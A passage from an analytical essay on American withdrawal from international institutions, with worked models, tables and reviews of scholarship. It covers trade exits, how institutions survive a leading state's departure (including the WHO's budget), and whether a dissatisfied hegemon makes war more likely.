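Here b is the weight voters give the issue and Ψ is the value of holding office. The left side is the votes a candidate gains by giving the losers slightly more. The right side is the votes the candidate loses among the winners, plus the cost of redistributing.

If redistribution cost nothing, both candidates would divide income in proportion to group size, and neither would leave the agreement, because leaving would only shrink total income. Because redistribution is costly, both let the winners keep more than a proportional share, and H lets them keep more than L does. Leaving the agreement reduces the winners' share without any transfers, so it can replace redistribution. Each candidate leaves if γ is below a threshold, which rises with the winners' share inside the agreement and is at least as high for H as for L.

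The table shows this calculation with values that Melnick uses for one of his graphs. Sixty percent of voters are losers, the winners' share outside the agreement is 40 percent, κ is 2.5 for H, and b and Ψ are both 1.

| Winners' share inside the agreement | L leaves if the agreement adds less than | H leaves if it adds less than | If it adds 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.6 percent | 3.1 percent | Both stay |
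| 80 percent | 6.6 percent | 13.1 percent | L stays, H leaves |
| 90 percent | 10.5 percent | 21.3 percent | Both leave |

In the middle row, the agreement adds 10 percent. If L wins, each winner gets 1.32 and each loser 0.95. If H wins, everyone gets 1. The losers are better off with H, although the country as a whole is poorer. In the first row, where both candidates stay, L offers each loser 1.03 and H only 0.96, so the losers are better off with L. As inequality grows, the losers have reason to switch from L to H.

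Melnick thinks this happened to the Republican Party, which supported free trade and disliked redistribution. In 1992 Pat Buchanan opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement and won 23 percent of the vote in the party's presidential primaries. By 2016 most Republican voters thought free trade was bad for the economy.

Leaving wins votes only in some cases of the model, although Melnick describes it as a way to win them. In the middle row, leaving lowers H's chance of victory from about 47 to 42 percent. He leaves anyway because he would otherwise have to promise transfers that cost him more than the votes are worth. With these values, leaving wins him votes only if the agreement adds less than about 5 percent. So the model partly explains why a party that dislikes redistribution would rather leave, even when voters would reward it for staying and compensating the losers.

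The model also rests on the assumption that leaving makes incomes more equal, which Melnick suggests researchers test. Tariffs may not have that effect because, as Walt points out, American buyers pay most of their cost. The losers might still vote for a candidate who promised to help them with tariffs, but they would not get that help.

The model applies to economic agreements, and 127 of the 188 exits from international organisations that Melnick counts worldwide between 1945 and 2014 were from economic ones. It does not explain why a government would leave an anti-corruption group, since membership does not affect anyone's wages. Explaining that requires a broader account of domestic change, in which a new coalition comes to power and dislikes an organisation for other reasons, such as disagreements over climate or national sovereignty. Melnick is sceptical of cultural explanations because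 they don't explain why countries joined in the first place, but the coalition that joined may not have shared the beliefs of the one that left.

### What the public will pay for

In *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, the historian Stephen Wertheim (2026) argues that public support for American power was always conditional. He says voters accepted American dominance in the 1990s because the world was not very threatening and dominance required little sacrifice from them. Foreign policy experts in both parties now see serious threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but voters have not agreed to sacrifice more to meet them.

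Wertheim's evidence in October 2026 comes mainly from budgets and elections. Over the past decade, while the government said it was preparing for rivalry with major powers, defence spending grew more slowly than the economy. In 2024 a commission that Congress set up recommended raising it from about 3 percent of national output to Cold War levels, which ranged from 5 to 17 percent. The commissioners admitted this would require higher taxes and cuts to pensions and health care. Neither party ran on such a programme. Voters had also elected Obama and Trump, who both promised less war abroad and more attention to problems at home.

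Polls do not show that the public wants to leave international institutions. In a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), 60 percent of Americans wanted the country to take an active part in world affairs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. The same proportion thought the benefits of its role exceeded the costs, up from 54 percent. *Americans Actually Support U.S. Global Leadership*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that majorities of both parties and of independents supported an active role.

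These findings are compatible with Wertheim's. A person can favour an active role and oppose a tax increase to pay for one, and the general question does not mention the tax. But the findings make it hard to argue that public demand drove the exits. Most of the 66 bodies cost an American taxpayer almost nothing, and few voters had heard of them. Public indifference may have mattered more, because a president who wanted to leave would lose few votes. According to Melnick, survey experiments by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in 2020 found that Republicans tended to support withdrawals and Democrats to oppose them. A president who depends on Republican votes therefore has some reason to leave, whatever the average American thinks.

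### Three explanations and the record

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, makes the best-known case for surplus advantage. In *The Age of American Unilateralism*, Beckley (2025) writes that the United States is "going rogue" partly "because it can". Exports make up 11 percent of its output, against a world average of 30 percent. Banks and traders use the dollar in half of world trade and nearly 90 percent of international financial transactions, which makes American sanctions powerful. About 70 countries depend on American protection. He adds that drones, long-range missiles and automation are reducing the country's need for foreign bases and workers. In the compliance condition, his argument means that p is high and rising.

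Beckley also argues that the order defeated the threats it was built for and now helps China and Russia, while allies spend too little on their own defence. He blames the uneven effects of trade within the United States as well. One in three American factory jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2020, and nearly all net job growth went to the richest fifth of postal districts. His account therefore includes all three mechanisms, but they do not fit every act equally well.

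| Act | Surplus advantage | Declining returns | Domestic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the Appellate Body | Partly: a large market can bargain without judges | Yes: rulings weakened American trade defences | Little: both parties did it |
| Exits of 2017–20 and returns of 2021 | No: the American lead hardly changed | No: the costs hardly changed | Yes: the party in power changed |
| Tariffs since 2025 | Yes against dependent allies, less so against China | Partly: Trump objects to trade deficits | Yes: they appeal to the losers from trade |
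| Threats over Greenland | Yes: Denmark needs American protection | No: American forces already had a base there | Only through Trump himself |
| The 66 bodies | Little: few of them limited the country | Little: the sums were small | Yes: many work on causes his coalition opposes |
| GRECO and the human rights review | Partly: a strong state can ignore criticism | No: taking part cost almost nothing | Yes, but as ideology, not lost income |

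The United States' return to international institutions in 2021 is the best evidence that domestic change explains its withdrawals. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, although it was about as powerful as before and the agreement had not changed. The same pattern counts against Beckley's (2020) *Rogue Superpower*, which told readers not to expect the United States to resume its old role after Trump left office, since it partly did so for four years. Beckley could reply that Biden's term was only an interruption, and that Biden kept the tariffs on China and the blockade at the WTO.

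That reply is fair for trade, where domestic change explains least. The complaint continued under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, so it probably reflects the country's position more than any one coalition. Losing cases about duties on subsidised or underpriced imports also hurt the United States more as China grew. But if declining returns were the cause, we would expect the United States to offer to restore the court in exchange for better terms. In 2020 USTR said it supported a rules-based trading system and called for reform, but in April 2026 it asked other members to reflect on whether a reformed system was possible at all. If the government no longer says what terms it would accept, it may no longer want the court. This fits surplus advantage better, because a country with a huge market usually does better bargaining with each partner separately than going before a judge.

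Surplus advantage also explains whom Trump pressed hardest. According to Walt, the EU accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, hoping he would keep backing Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised investments in return for lower tariffs. All of them rely on American forces. China does not, and when it restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need, the two governments agreed to a truce. So the United States had a large advantage over its allies and a much smaller one over China, its main rival. In *What Americans Think About American Power Today*, Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) report that nearly two-thirds of Americans think China is at least as powerful as the United States, and that most believe their country is declining.

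The cost argument is least convincing for withdrawals from institutions, though the administration uses it most often there. The United States gave the WHO about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, roughly what the US military spends in fourteen hours, and it could have cut its payments and kept its vote. The foreign policy writer Gideon Rose argues in *After Hegemony* that Washington is tired of the burdens of leadership. That is plausible for wars and alliances, but it doesn't explain why a government would refuse to attend a meeting in Geneva.

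Domestic change explains the timing and the choice of targets better than the other two explanations do. It doesn't explain why the acts did so little immediate harm to the United States, or why so many governments gave in. Both outcomes depended on American power, which every president since 1945 has had but few have used in this way.

### What to call it

Walt calls the United States a predatory hegemon, meaning a dominant power that tries to gain more than its partner from every dealing, with allies as well as rivals. Such a power prefers a deal that benefits it and hurts its partner to one in which both gain but the partner gains more. Walt admits that all great powers exploit others at times, citing Nixon's treatment of the allies in 1971. But he thinks American leaders generally wanted their allies to prosper during the Cold War, because they needed strong allies against the Soviet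 Union.

Walt's label fits the tariffs, the threats over Greenland and the campaign at the International Maritime Organization better than it fits the 66 withdrawals. A predator would want to keep its seat wherever it could use it to extract something, and the United States received no payment for staying in the Lead and Zinc Study Group. Walt's explanation is also more personal than his label suggests. He traces predation to Trump's view of all relationships as transactions and to the departure of the advisers who restrained him in his first term, and he does not think it is a sensible response to the rise of other powers. If he is right, another president with the same power might behave differently.

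The administration argues that the institutions, not the United States, have changed. Rubio called the 66 bodies redundant, wasteful or "captured" by interests opposed to America's (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). In the same announcement, he argued that a system designed to keep the peace had turned into a sprawling structure of global governance (Dawan Africa, *US to Withdraw from 66 International Organizations*, 2026). He and Kennedy also accused the WHO of abandoning its core mission during the COVID-19 pandemic. This argument resembles Rauch's suggestion that an order can drift from its founder's design.

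Some critics of Trump also find fault with the existing institutions. *A Free World That Works* (Beckley 2025) describes the UN, the WTO and the WHO as gridlocked or taken over by autocracies. Beckley would sideline any body that does not advance American security, prosperity and leverage. But he wants the United States to build a tighter group of allies in their place, and he had warned that Trump's tariffs and territorial claims would break up such alliances.

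The administration's case is strongest against the Appellate Body, because USTR cites the articles it believes the judges broke, so others can check the claim. The case is weakest for the 66 organizations. In the memorandum, the administration gives one reason for all of them, that they are contrary to American interests, and does not explain how this applies to both an anti-piracy agreement in Asia and a fund for children's schooling in emergencies. The charge that institutions have drifted from their original purpose also fits some of them badly. GRECO, for example, still does what it was set up to do, which is to check whether its members follow anti-corruption standards.

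A third group doubts that there was ever much of an order to betray. Jones and Hameiri's evidence of Western rule-breaking supports this view. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos that his country had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. The Japanese steel case supports him, because the United States has acknowledged the ruling for a quarter of a century, under presidents of both parties, without fully carrying it out.

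But a government can exempt itself from a rule and still be willing to discuss it. In November 2020, two years after Trump first withdrew the United States from the Human Rights Council, his government still sent a delegation to Geneva for the regular review of the American human rights record. The delegates defended that record and listened to other countries' recommendations. Six years later, with Trump again president, the United States sent no delegation to its review.

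## What happens to institutions after the leading state leaves

The leading state's gain from leaving an institution, its unilateral payoff (p), depends partly on how the remaining members respond. They may pay the departed state's share and carry on, change the rules now that it can't object, or let the institution decline.

### Whether institutions need a leading state

Kindleberger's view that the world economy needs one state to stabilise it grew into hegemonic stability theory. On this theory, states cooperate because a dominant state supplies the money and rewards or punishes the others, so an institution should decay once that state withdraws. Mearsheimer and other realists expect this to happen to today's order.

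The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in his 1984 book *After Hegemony* that institutions can outlast the dominance of the state that built them. He accepted that a dominant state makes institutions easier to create, but he thought self-interested states have reason to keep them once they exist. Institutions give members information about what the others are doing and save them from negotiating every deal from scratch. They also bring the same governments together repeatedly, so a state that cheats today risks losing cooperation later.

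Keohane also pointed out that an institution is easier to maintain than to create. Suppose that after the leader leaves, an institution still gives the other members a net benefit of 5 units a year. If they value each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's, the institution is worth 50 units to them today. They would not spend 60 units to found it, but they would keep it if it already existed.

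But Keohane was writing about a leader that had grown weaker. In the early 1980s the United States still belonged to most of the institutions he discussed and paid its dues. An exit is a harder test because the institution loses the leader's money and support at once, and the leader may turn against it.

### What the remaining members need

When the leading state leaves an institution, the institution loses resources and, because the rejection is public, some of its legitimacy. In *Who can pick up the pieces?*, Heinkelmann-Wild argues that another state can compensate for these losses only if it is willing to lead, able to find the resources, and accepted by the other members. An organisation's own staff can sometimes compensate instead.

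The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, while Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The organization survived, but the United States never rejoined, and Britain left in 2012.

An institution with authority of its own is better placed to survive the leading state's departure. Members lose more by abandoning an institution that has precise rules, a large secretariat and the power to monitor them, and its officials can campaign for funds. Widely shared norms also help. Few governments want to be seen leaving a human rights body, even if they dislike its work.

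The remaining members must also gain enough to continue, and that depends on what the leader contributed. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the European members wanted to keep it. But Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for trade and investment, and American sanctions frightened European companies away. Iran began breaking the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, well above the 3.67 percent the deal allowed. The Paris climate agreement also loses much without the United States, a very large emitter, but the United States did not punish other countries for staying in it.

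### The record of 115 American withdrawals

Heinkelmann-Wild tested these conditions on the 115 withdrawals in the earlier version of his data. He compared each institution in the ten years before and after the United States withdrew by how many states took part, whether they funded the budget or followed the rules, and whether they kept meeting. He classed an institution as resilient only if all three measures held steady or improved, and as decaying if any one declined.

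By this standard, about 65 percent of the institutions were resilient. Organisations were resilient more often than agreements (40 of 50, compared with 36 of 65). These counts add up to 76, one more than the total he reports, but a single case makes little difference to the overall rate.

He then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an outcome. If P is the probability that an institution is resilient, his model without control variables is

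ln[P/(1 − P)] = −0.95 + 0.11N − 1.91R + 1.91A + 1.72H.

N is the number of powerful members that do not depend heavily on trade with the United States. R is 1 if cooperation brings little benefit without the United States, or if Washington undermines the institution from outside, and 0 otherwise. A is an index of the institution's authority, and H is 1 if it deals with human rights. The table applies the formula to an institution with no authority of its own and no human rights role.

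| Other powerful members | Chance of resilience if the United States is not needed | Chance if it is needed or undermines the institution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 54 percent | 15 percent |
| 20 | 78 percent | 34 percent |

All four factors remain statistically significant when Heinkelmann-Wild adds six control variables. In that model, a one-point rise in the authority index raises the chance of resilience by about 38 percentage points, and a human rights role raises it by 28, while the leader's continuing importance lowers it by 29. Each additional powerful member, a potential alternative leader, adds only 2.5 points, but institutions differ widely in how many such members they have, and moving from the fewest to the most adds 62 points.

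These results count against both sides of the older debate. Most institutions survived after the leader left, as Keohane would expect, but they did worse where the leader still held something the other states needed.

The measure of that need is the weakest part of the study. Heinkelmann-Wild based it on newspapers, think-tank reports and academic work, whose writers often already knew how the institution was doing. If they called cooperation without the United States pointless because it was already failing, the measure partly records the outcome it is meant to explain. When he used the size of the American economy instead, he found no significant effect.

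The other measures have problems too. Heinkelmann-Wild's model counts states that could lead, whether or not they do. The share of powerful members has no significant effect, and neither do several components of the authority index when he tests them separately. The data end in 2020, so he could follow the exits of Trump's first term for a few years at most. The United States may also choose to leave institutions that are already weak, or ones it expects to survive. He acknowledged in 2021 that he had not yet corrected for this.

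### When an exit kills an organisation

An organisation can decay for decades without closing. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied closures. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its headquarters. They did not count it as dead if a successor took over, as the WTO did from the GATT. By this definition, 136 of the 532 organisations died.

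They used a survival model, which estimates the risk that an organisation dies at a given age, provided it has lasted that long:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, x indicates a withdrawal in the previous year, and β is the estimated effect of that withdrawal. If β is zero, the withdrawal does not change the risk.

They found no significant effect from withdrawals in general. Most members are not essential, and a state usually leaves because it disagrees with the others, who may then agree more easily. Britain's difficult departure from the European Union even seems to have discouraged other members from leaving.

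An earlier version of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, covered 1815 to 2014 and found that an organisation's risk of death roughly tripled when a third of its members left. The published version, which starts in 1909, finds no significant effect. It omits two very small organisations, including CENTO, a Cold War alliance that lost three of its last four members in 1979. An organisation with one member is dead by definition, so such a case cannot show that departures cause death. Omitting the two organisations probably explains part of the change. The published version also counts only withdrawals from the year before, whereas the earlier one included the year of death.

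The departure of a founding member raises the risk that an organisation dies by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.664). But only 0.7 percent of organisations die each year, and the data contain only 74 withdrawals by founders, so a fivefold increase amounts to two or three extra deaths at most. In some cases, the same cause led to both the withdrawal and the death. For example, the Warsaw Pact's founders left, and the alliance dissolved, because the Cold War was ending.

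The most surprising result is that an organisation's estimated risk of death falls almost to zero after an economically powerful member leaves. Members count as economically powerful if they are in the top fifth of countries by output or among the organisation's three largest economies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can prompt reform or unite the remaining members.

That estimate is much weaker evidence than it looks. A β of about −37 almost certainly means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. There were about 100 of these exits, so at the usual death rate we would expect fewer than one death even if exits had no effect, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in two. The results for both founders and powerful members are also no longer statistically significant if exits are dated from when they took effect rather than when they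 were announced.

Over the longer record, only five of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left eventually died, and about half of the departing states came back. One of the five was the International Bauxite Association, which tried to coordinate exporters of aluminium ore. It could do little after losing Australia, which mined about 30 percent of the world's supply. Powerful states may tend to belong to sturdier organisations, which could help explain why so few died. The evidence suggests that a leading state's exit seldom kills an organisation, but it doesn't establish that the organisation benefits.

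### Replacing what the leader supplied

An institution's survival often depends on whether its members can get what the leader provided elsewhere. Cooley and colleagues describe an international order as a collection of goods, such as security, loans, market access and status. A state unhappy with its supply can ask the current supplier for a better arrangement, produce more itself or find another supplier. They call this goods substitution.

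The WTO no longer has a working court of appeal, so in 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The arrangement binds only the states that joined it, so it doesn't help in disputes with the United States. But the participants recovered much of what they had lost with little effort.

Other goods are much harder to replace. A group of governments can hire arbitrators within months, but American allies would need years and a lot of money to replace American military protection. A new supplier may also attach different conditions. Some scholars expect Chinese loans and aid to weaken the rules on corruption and human rights that Western donors promoted, though Western donors have often followed their own interests too.

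Substitution can begin before the leader leaves, because states that suspect it will cut off a good have reason to arrange an alternative. Each alternative weakens the leader's leverage over them, since a threat to withhold something works only on a state that cannot get it elsewhere. Cooley and colleagues argue that this process can end a state's dominance without a war, even if no rival sets out to change the military balance.

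### The World Health Organization after the American exit

The WHO seemed likely to survive an American exit because most of the other major powers belong to it, it has a large secretariat, and nearly every government values its work. In 2021 Heinkelmann-Wild cited it as an institution that had stayed resilient because its members relied on it during the pandemic. But Biden had cancelled the first withdrawal before it took effect, so the WHO's resilience wasn't really tested until the second.

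Much of the damage to the WHO came before the United States completed its exit in January 2026. According to Caixin Global (2025), the loss of American money left a $600 million gap in the 2025 budget. In May 2025 the members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025), 21 percent below the earlier figure of $5.3 billion. Drawing on Reuters and a South Korean newspaper, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that the headquarters merged 76 departments into 34. The organisation also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had in early 2025, about a quarter.

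The members tried to replace the money by raising their compulsory dues by 20 percent. But dues had covered only about 22 percent of the budget, according to Health Policy Watch, and the rest came from voluntary gifts. The members had agreed to the increase in principle in 2022, so it was not simply a response to the exit.

The table converts the main sums to yearly averages. Think Global Health put American dues for 2024–25 at $261 million, and Allen (2025), in *‘WHO Is a Cheap Date,’ Expert Says of China’s $500 Million Pledge*, quotes UN data on American donations in 2023. The amount raised by the higher dues is estimated from the 22 percent of all dues that the United States used to owe. The smaller pledges are the ones BusinessWorld lists for 2025–28.

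| Source | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| American dues lost | 130 |
| American voluntary gifts lost, at the 2023 level | 374 |
| Higher dues from other members | About 90 |
| Pledges from Switzerland, Sweden, Angola and Qatar | 17 |
| Chinese pledge of $500 million over five years | 100 |

Even if every promise brought new money, the total would replace only about two-fifths of what the United States gave. China's pledge may add very little new money, because its diplomats said the $500 million included compulsory dues as well as gifts and other projects. China owed $175 million in dues for the two years 2024–25. With a 20 percent increase, five years of dues would come to $525 million, more than the whole pledge. 林 reports that there was still no public record of any payment by October 2026.

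China now pays more in WHO dues than any other member, but Liu reports in *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. Germany, another possible leader, planned further cuts to its global health spending for 2027, with only a slight rise in its WHO dues, according to Sassmannshausen (2026) in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*. Both countries could pay more, so counting the members powerful enough to replace the leader is a misleading way to predict whether any of them will.

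The cuts hurt poorer countries most. Vanuatu's director of public health told Liu that global funding cuts were affecting its malaria, tuberculosis and HIV programmes. The United States and other donors were cutting their own aid programmes at the same time, so the WHO's losses explain only part of the effect.

WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus denied in September 2026 that the organisation was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). He may be right that the budget has stabilised, but at a much lower level. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would count the WHO as alive, while Heinkelmann-Wild would probably count it as decaying because the other members have not filled the gap.

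### The price of leaving

Heinkelmann-Wild also distinguishes between an institution's effectiveness and its purpose. After the leader leaves, an institution may work as well as before but serve a different purpose, or keep its purpose but lose the means to achieve it. It also matters to the leader whether the remaining members can exclude it from the institution's benefits.

In the earlier example, the order yields 100 a year and costs the leading state 30 to run. The state receives 45 percent of the benefits, so it gains 15 a year by staying. The table shows what it would get if it left.

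| What the other states do | Leader's yearly payoff | Change from staying |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the order and cannot exclude the leader | 45 | +30 |
| Maintain half of it and cannot exclude the leader | 22.5 | +7.5 |
| Maintain the order and exclude the leader | 0 | −15 |
| Let it collapse | 0 | −15 |

If the leader cannot be excluded from the order's benefits, and the order either survives whole or collapses, the leader gains by leaving whenever the chance of survival is above one in three. The resilience that Keohane described can therefore reduce what the leader loses by leaving. For example, the WHO helps choose the strains for each year's flu vaccines and publishes its advice. American manufacturers can use that advice whether or not the United States pays, but only while the WHO can afford the work.

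The leading state also loses its say over the rules. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, after American negotiators withdrew from the talks. The United States does not have to join it, but American drug companies may still have to deal with governments that do.

A state that leaves an agreement loses more when the remaining members exclude it from the benefits they give one another. After Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the other 11 countries kept most of the agreement but suspended 22 provisions, many of them on patents and copyright that Washington had wanted. They also cut tariffs for one another. By the spring of 2019, Japan was charging 38.5 percent on American beef and 26.6 percent on Australian beef. To get comparable tariffs, the United States had to negotiate a separate deal with Japan, which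 took effect in January 2020. It regained market access because Japan needed American goodwill, but it did not get the suspended provisions back.

When an institution collapses, the leading state may lose benefits it had stopped noticing. The Iran deal gave inspectors wide access to nuclear sites, and the United States lost much of the information they provided as Iran restricted their work. A later government cannot easily recover such benefits because it has to persuade other states to rebuild the institution.

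If the institution survives, the leading state can usually return, but it may owe back dues. When the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, it owed $619 million.

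## Whether a dissatisfied leading state makes war more likely

Organski and his followers assumed that the leading state was satisfied, so they never asked whether a dissatisfied leading state is as dangerous as a dissatisfied challenger. Such a state might attack another country to change a rule or replace a government. It might also attack a rising state to stop it from building an order the leading state expects to dislike. But it may instead stop defending the existing order, which could make a war over that order less likely.

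### Eight kinds of transition

Rauch extends power transition theory by giving the leading and rising states each a level of satisfaction and a will to power, his term for readiness to use resources to shape the world. Will to power depends on how active a state is abroad, whether it has a particular order it wants to establish, and how willing it is to use force. Rauch thinks it varies by degree but treats it as present or absent to limit the number of cases. He gets eight cases by also assuming that the rising state has it, since a state without it would not try to take over.

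| Rising state | Leading state | Leading state's will to power | What Rauch expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Absent | Peace: the leader hands over its role |
| Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Absent | Peace: the leader wants to be left alone |
| Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Absent | Peace: the leader resigns itself to change |
| Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | Absent | Peace: the leader wants to be left alone |
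| Satisfied | Satisfied | Present | Uncertain: the two may lead together |
| Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Present | Uncertain, and more dangerous |
| Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Present | War is likely |
| Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | Present | War is likely, perhaps even more so |

A leading state that dislikes the order and has lost its will to power has little reason to fight for it. Even a dissatisfied challenger can then rewrite the rules without a war. A leading state that dislikes the order but keeps its will to power wants to stay dominant and change the rules. A challenger that is satisfied with the rules may then defend them against the state that wrote them. The two could still avoid war, but they would find it hard to run the order together.

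In this table, whether Rauch expects peace, uncertainty or war never depends on the leading state's satisfaction. If the leader lacks will to power, Rauch expects peace in all four cases. The leader's dissatisfaction only makes an uncertain transition more dangerous and, Rauch speculates, a likely war even more likely. But dissatisfaction may also change the leader's will to power, by making the state either tired of leading or determined to remake the order.

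The table is partly true by definition, because willingness to use force is part of will to power. A leading state that won't use force won't start a war, whatever else it wants. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure will to power before a crisis, for example from military budgets and deployments.

Scholars would also disagree about where to put the United States and China in the table. Steve Chan considers the United States revisionist and China mostly not, which suggests the sixth row. Tadeusz Kugler's evidence about the South China Sea suggests the last row. If American voters are as unwilling to pay for primacy as Wertheim believes, the United States may be moving towards the top half of the table.

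### Fighting to prevent a rival's order

A leading state may accept the present order but fear the one its challenger would build. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why such a state might fight even if both sides know each other's strength and aims.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of them, and the winner would take the remaining 80 a year. The leading state has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only a 40 percent chance from next year on.

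If the leading state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will have a 60 percent chance of winning a war and could expect 48 a year from one, so it will demand at least that much. This would leave the leading state no more than 52 a year. A patient leading state will therefore attack now, since 56 is more than 52.

Both states would be better off if they agreed to split the benefits 60–40 forever. The leading state would get more than 56, and the rising state would get far more than the 24 it could expect from a war today. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand 48, and it can't bind itself now to accept only 40 later.

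More generally, let k be the fraction of the benefits that war destroys and s the shift in the chance of winning. A very patient leading state fights if

s(1 − k) > k.

In the example, s is 0.3 and k is 0.2, so the left side is 0.24 and the state attacks. It would not have attacked over a shift of 25 percentage points or less. If war destroys 10 percent of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 points is enough to cause an attack. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

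Patience makes war more likely here, because a patient leading state cares more about the years when it will be weak. In the first year, the rising state can offer the leading state all 100 in return for peace. If the leading state values each year at 90 percent of the one before, waiting is worth 568 and fighting 560, so it waits. At 95 percent, waiting is worth 1,088 and fighting 1,120, so it fights.

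The condition can hold whether or not the leading state is satisfied with the present order. A state that is content with the order's rules may still attack to protect them. Powell gives Britain in 1939 as an example of a state that fought because it understood its opponent. British leaders had made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they became more willing to fight as they became more certain that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. Britain was trying to preserve the existing order, but it is a weak example of preventive war because it waited until Germany had invaded Poland.

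Powell's model includes each state's share of the benefits but not the rules of the order. Adding rules shows how fear of a future order could lead to war. If the leading state's chance of winning falls only to 50 percent, it can keep 60 a year by waiting and has no reason to fight. But if the rising state's rules would make each unit of that share worth a tenth less to the leader, the 60 would be worth only 54, and the leader would prefer war.

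The shift in power still has to be large and fast. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell acknowledges that this requirement may make the explanation look doubtful. States can offset part of a shift by spending more on arms, and economic growth changes the balance slowly enough for the two sides to adjust their bargain each year. The explanation is more convincing when a rival is about to gain something that changes the balance abruptly, such as its first nuclear weapon or a breakthrough in AI.

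Can and Chan (2022), both at Fudan University in Shanghai, apply the idea of preventive war to the United States and China in *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* They argue that the United States is dissatisfied with the transition and has started a preventive competition to halt China's rise. They expect nuclear weapons to confine the contest to diplomacy, which fits the result that no shift in power justifies a sufficiently destructive war. But the dissatisfaction they describe is about losing first place. A government can feel that way and still like the order's rules, so their argument doesn't show that dissatisfaction with the order drives the competition.

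### Wars in a world with one great power

A leading state with no equal can still fight weaker countries. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro argues that a world with one great power is not peaceful, whatever that power does. He describes the status quo in terms of borders, alignments between states and the distribution of power. The leading state can choose among three strategies towards it.

| Strategy | What the leading state does | Wars it tends to produce |
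|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Preserves all three parts of the status quo | Between the leading state and weak states that resist it |
| Offensive dominance | Changes at least one part in its own favour | The same kind, but more of them |
| Disengagement | Lets other states change the status quo | Among other states, including nuclear powers |

During the Cold War, a weak state that felt threatened by one superpower could look to the other for protection. When there is only one great power, a weak state that feels threatened by it has no other protector. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Such a state can't be sure what the leading state intends, so it arms itself, if possible with nuclear weapons. The leading state wants to prevent this because it could hardly coerce or overthrow a nuclear-armed government. If the weak state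 refuses to give up its weapons programme, the leading state may attack before the programme succeeds.

A leading state can go to war even if it only wants to preserve the status quo. Monteiro classes American strategy from 1990 to 2001 as mostly defensive, yet the United States fought Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999. From late 2001 to 2005 its strategy in the Middle East was offensive, and it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. That is two wars in about 12 years under the first strategy and two in about four years under the second. The difference fits the idea that a leading state fights more often when it wants to change the status quo, but the war in Afghanistan followed an attack on the United States, and four wars are too few to compare rates with any confidence.

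The United States has not disengaged worldwide since the Cold War, so Monteiro has no direct evidence about that strategy. His nearest case is the 1999 war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil area of Kashmir, which began while the United States was busy in Kosovo. The connection is uncertain, because Pakistan had started planning such an operation years earlier. If Monteiro is right, Rauch's peaceful transitions may be peaceful only for the two states at the top, because a leading state that wants to be left alone can give up its position without a fight and leave other countries to fight one another.

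Monteiro counts the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent. The great powers were at war for an average of 18 percent of the time between 1816 and 1945, and 16 percent between 1946 and 1989. The great-power average therefore rose almost fourfold after 1989, partly because it no longer included the Soviet Union. The United States' own share only doubled, because it had fought in Korea and Vietnam during 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, or 30 percent.

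In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) makes the opposing case that American dominance was peaceful as well as durable. No other state was strong enough to compete for leadership, and the United States could keep the other major powers from competing with one another. He thought the main danger was that the United States would disengage.

In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) replied that the period since 1990 was the most peaceful on record, citing the number of wars, the number of people killed and each person's chance of dying in organised violence. He considered Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Monteiro's own figures support this complaint, since without those two wars the United States was at war in only two of the 22 years. Wohlforth added that both wars soon became campaigns against insurgents, which a theory about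 relations between states does not easily explain. Those campaigns caused well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990.

Monteiro measures how often the leading state fights, while Wohlforth measures how much war there is in the world, so both can be right. Monteiro's measure is more relevant to whether a dissatisfied leading state starts wars, but neither scholar measures American satisfaction with the order.

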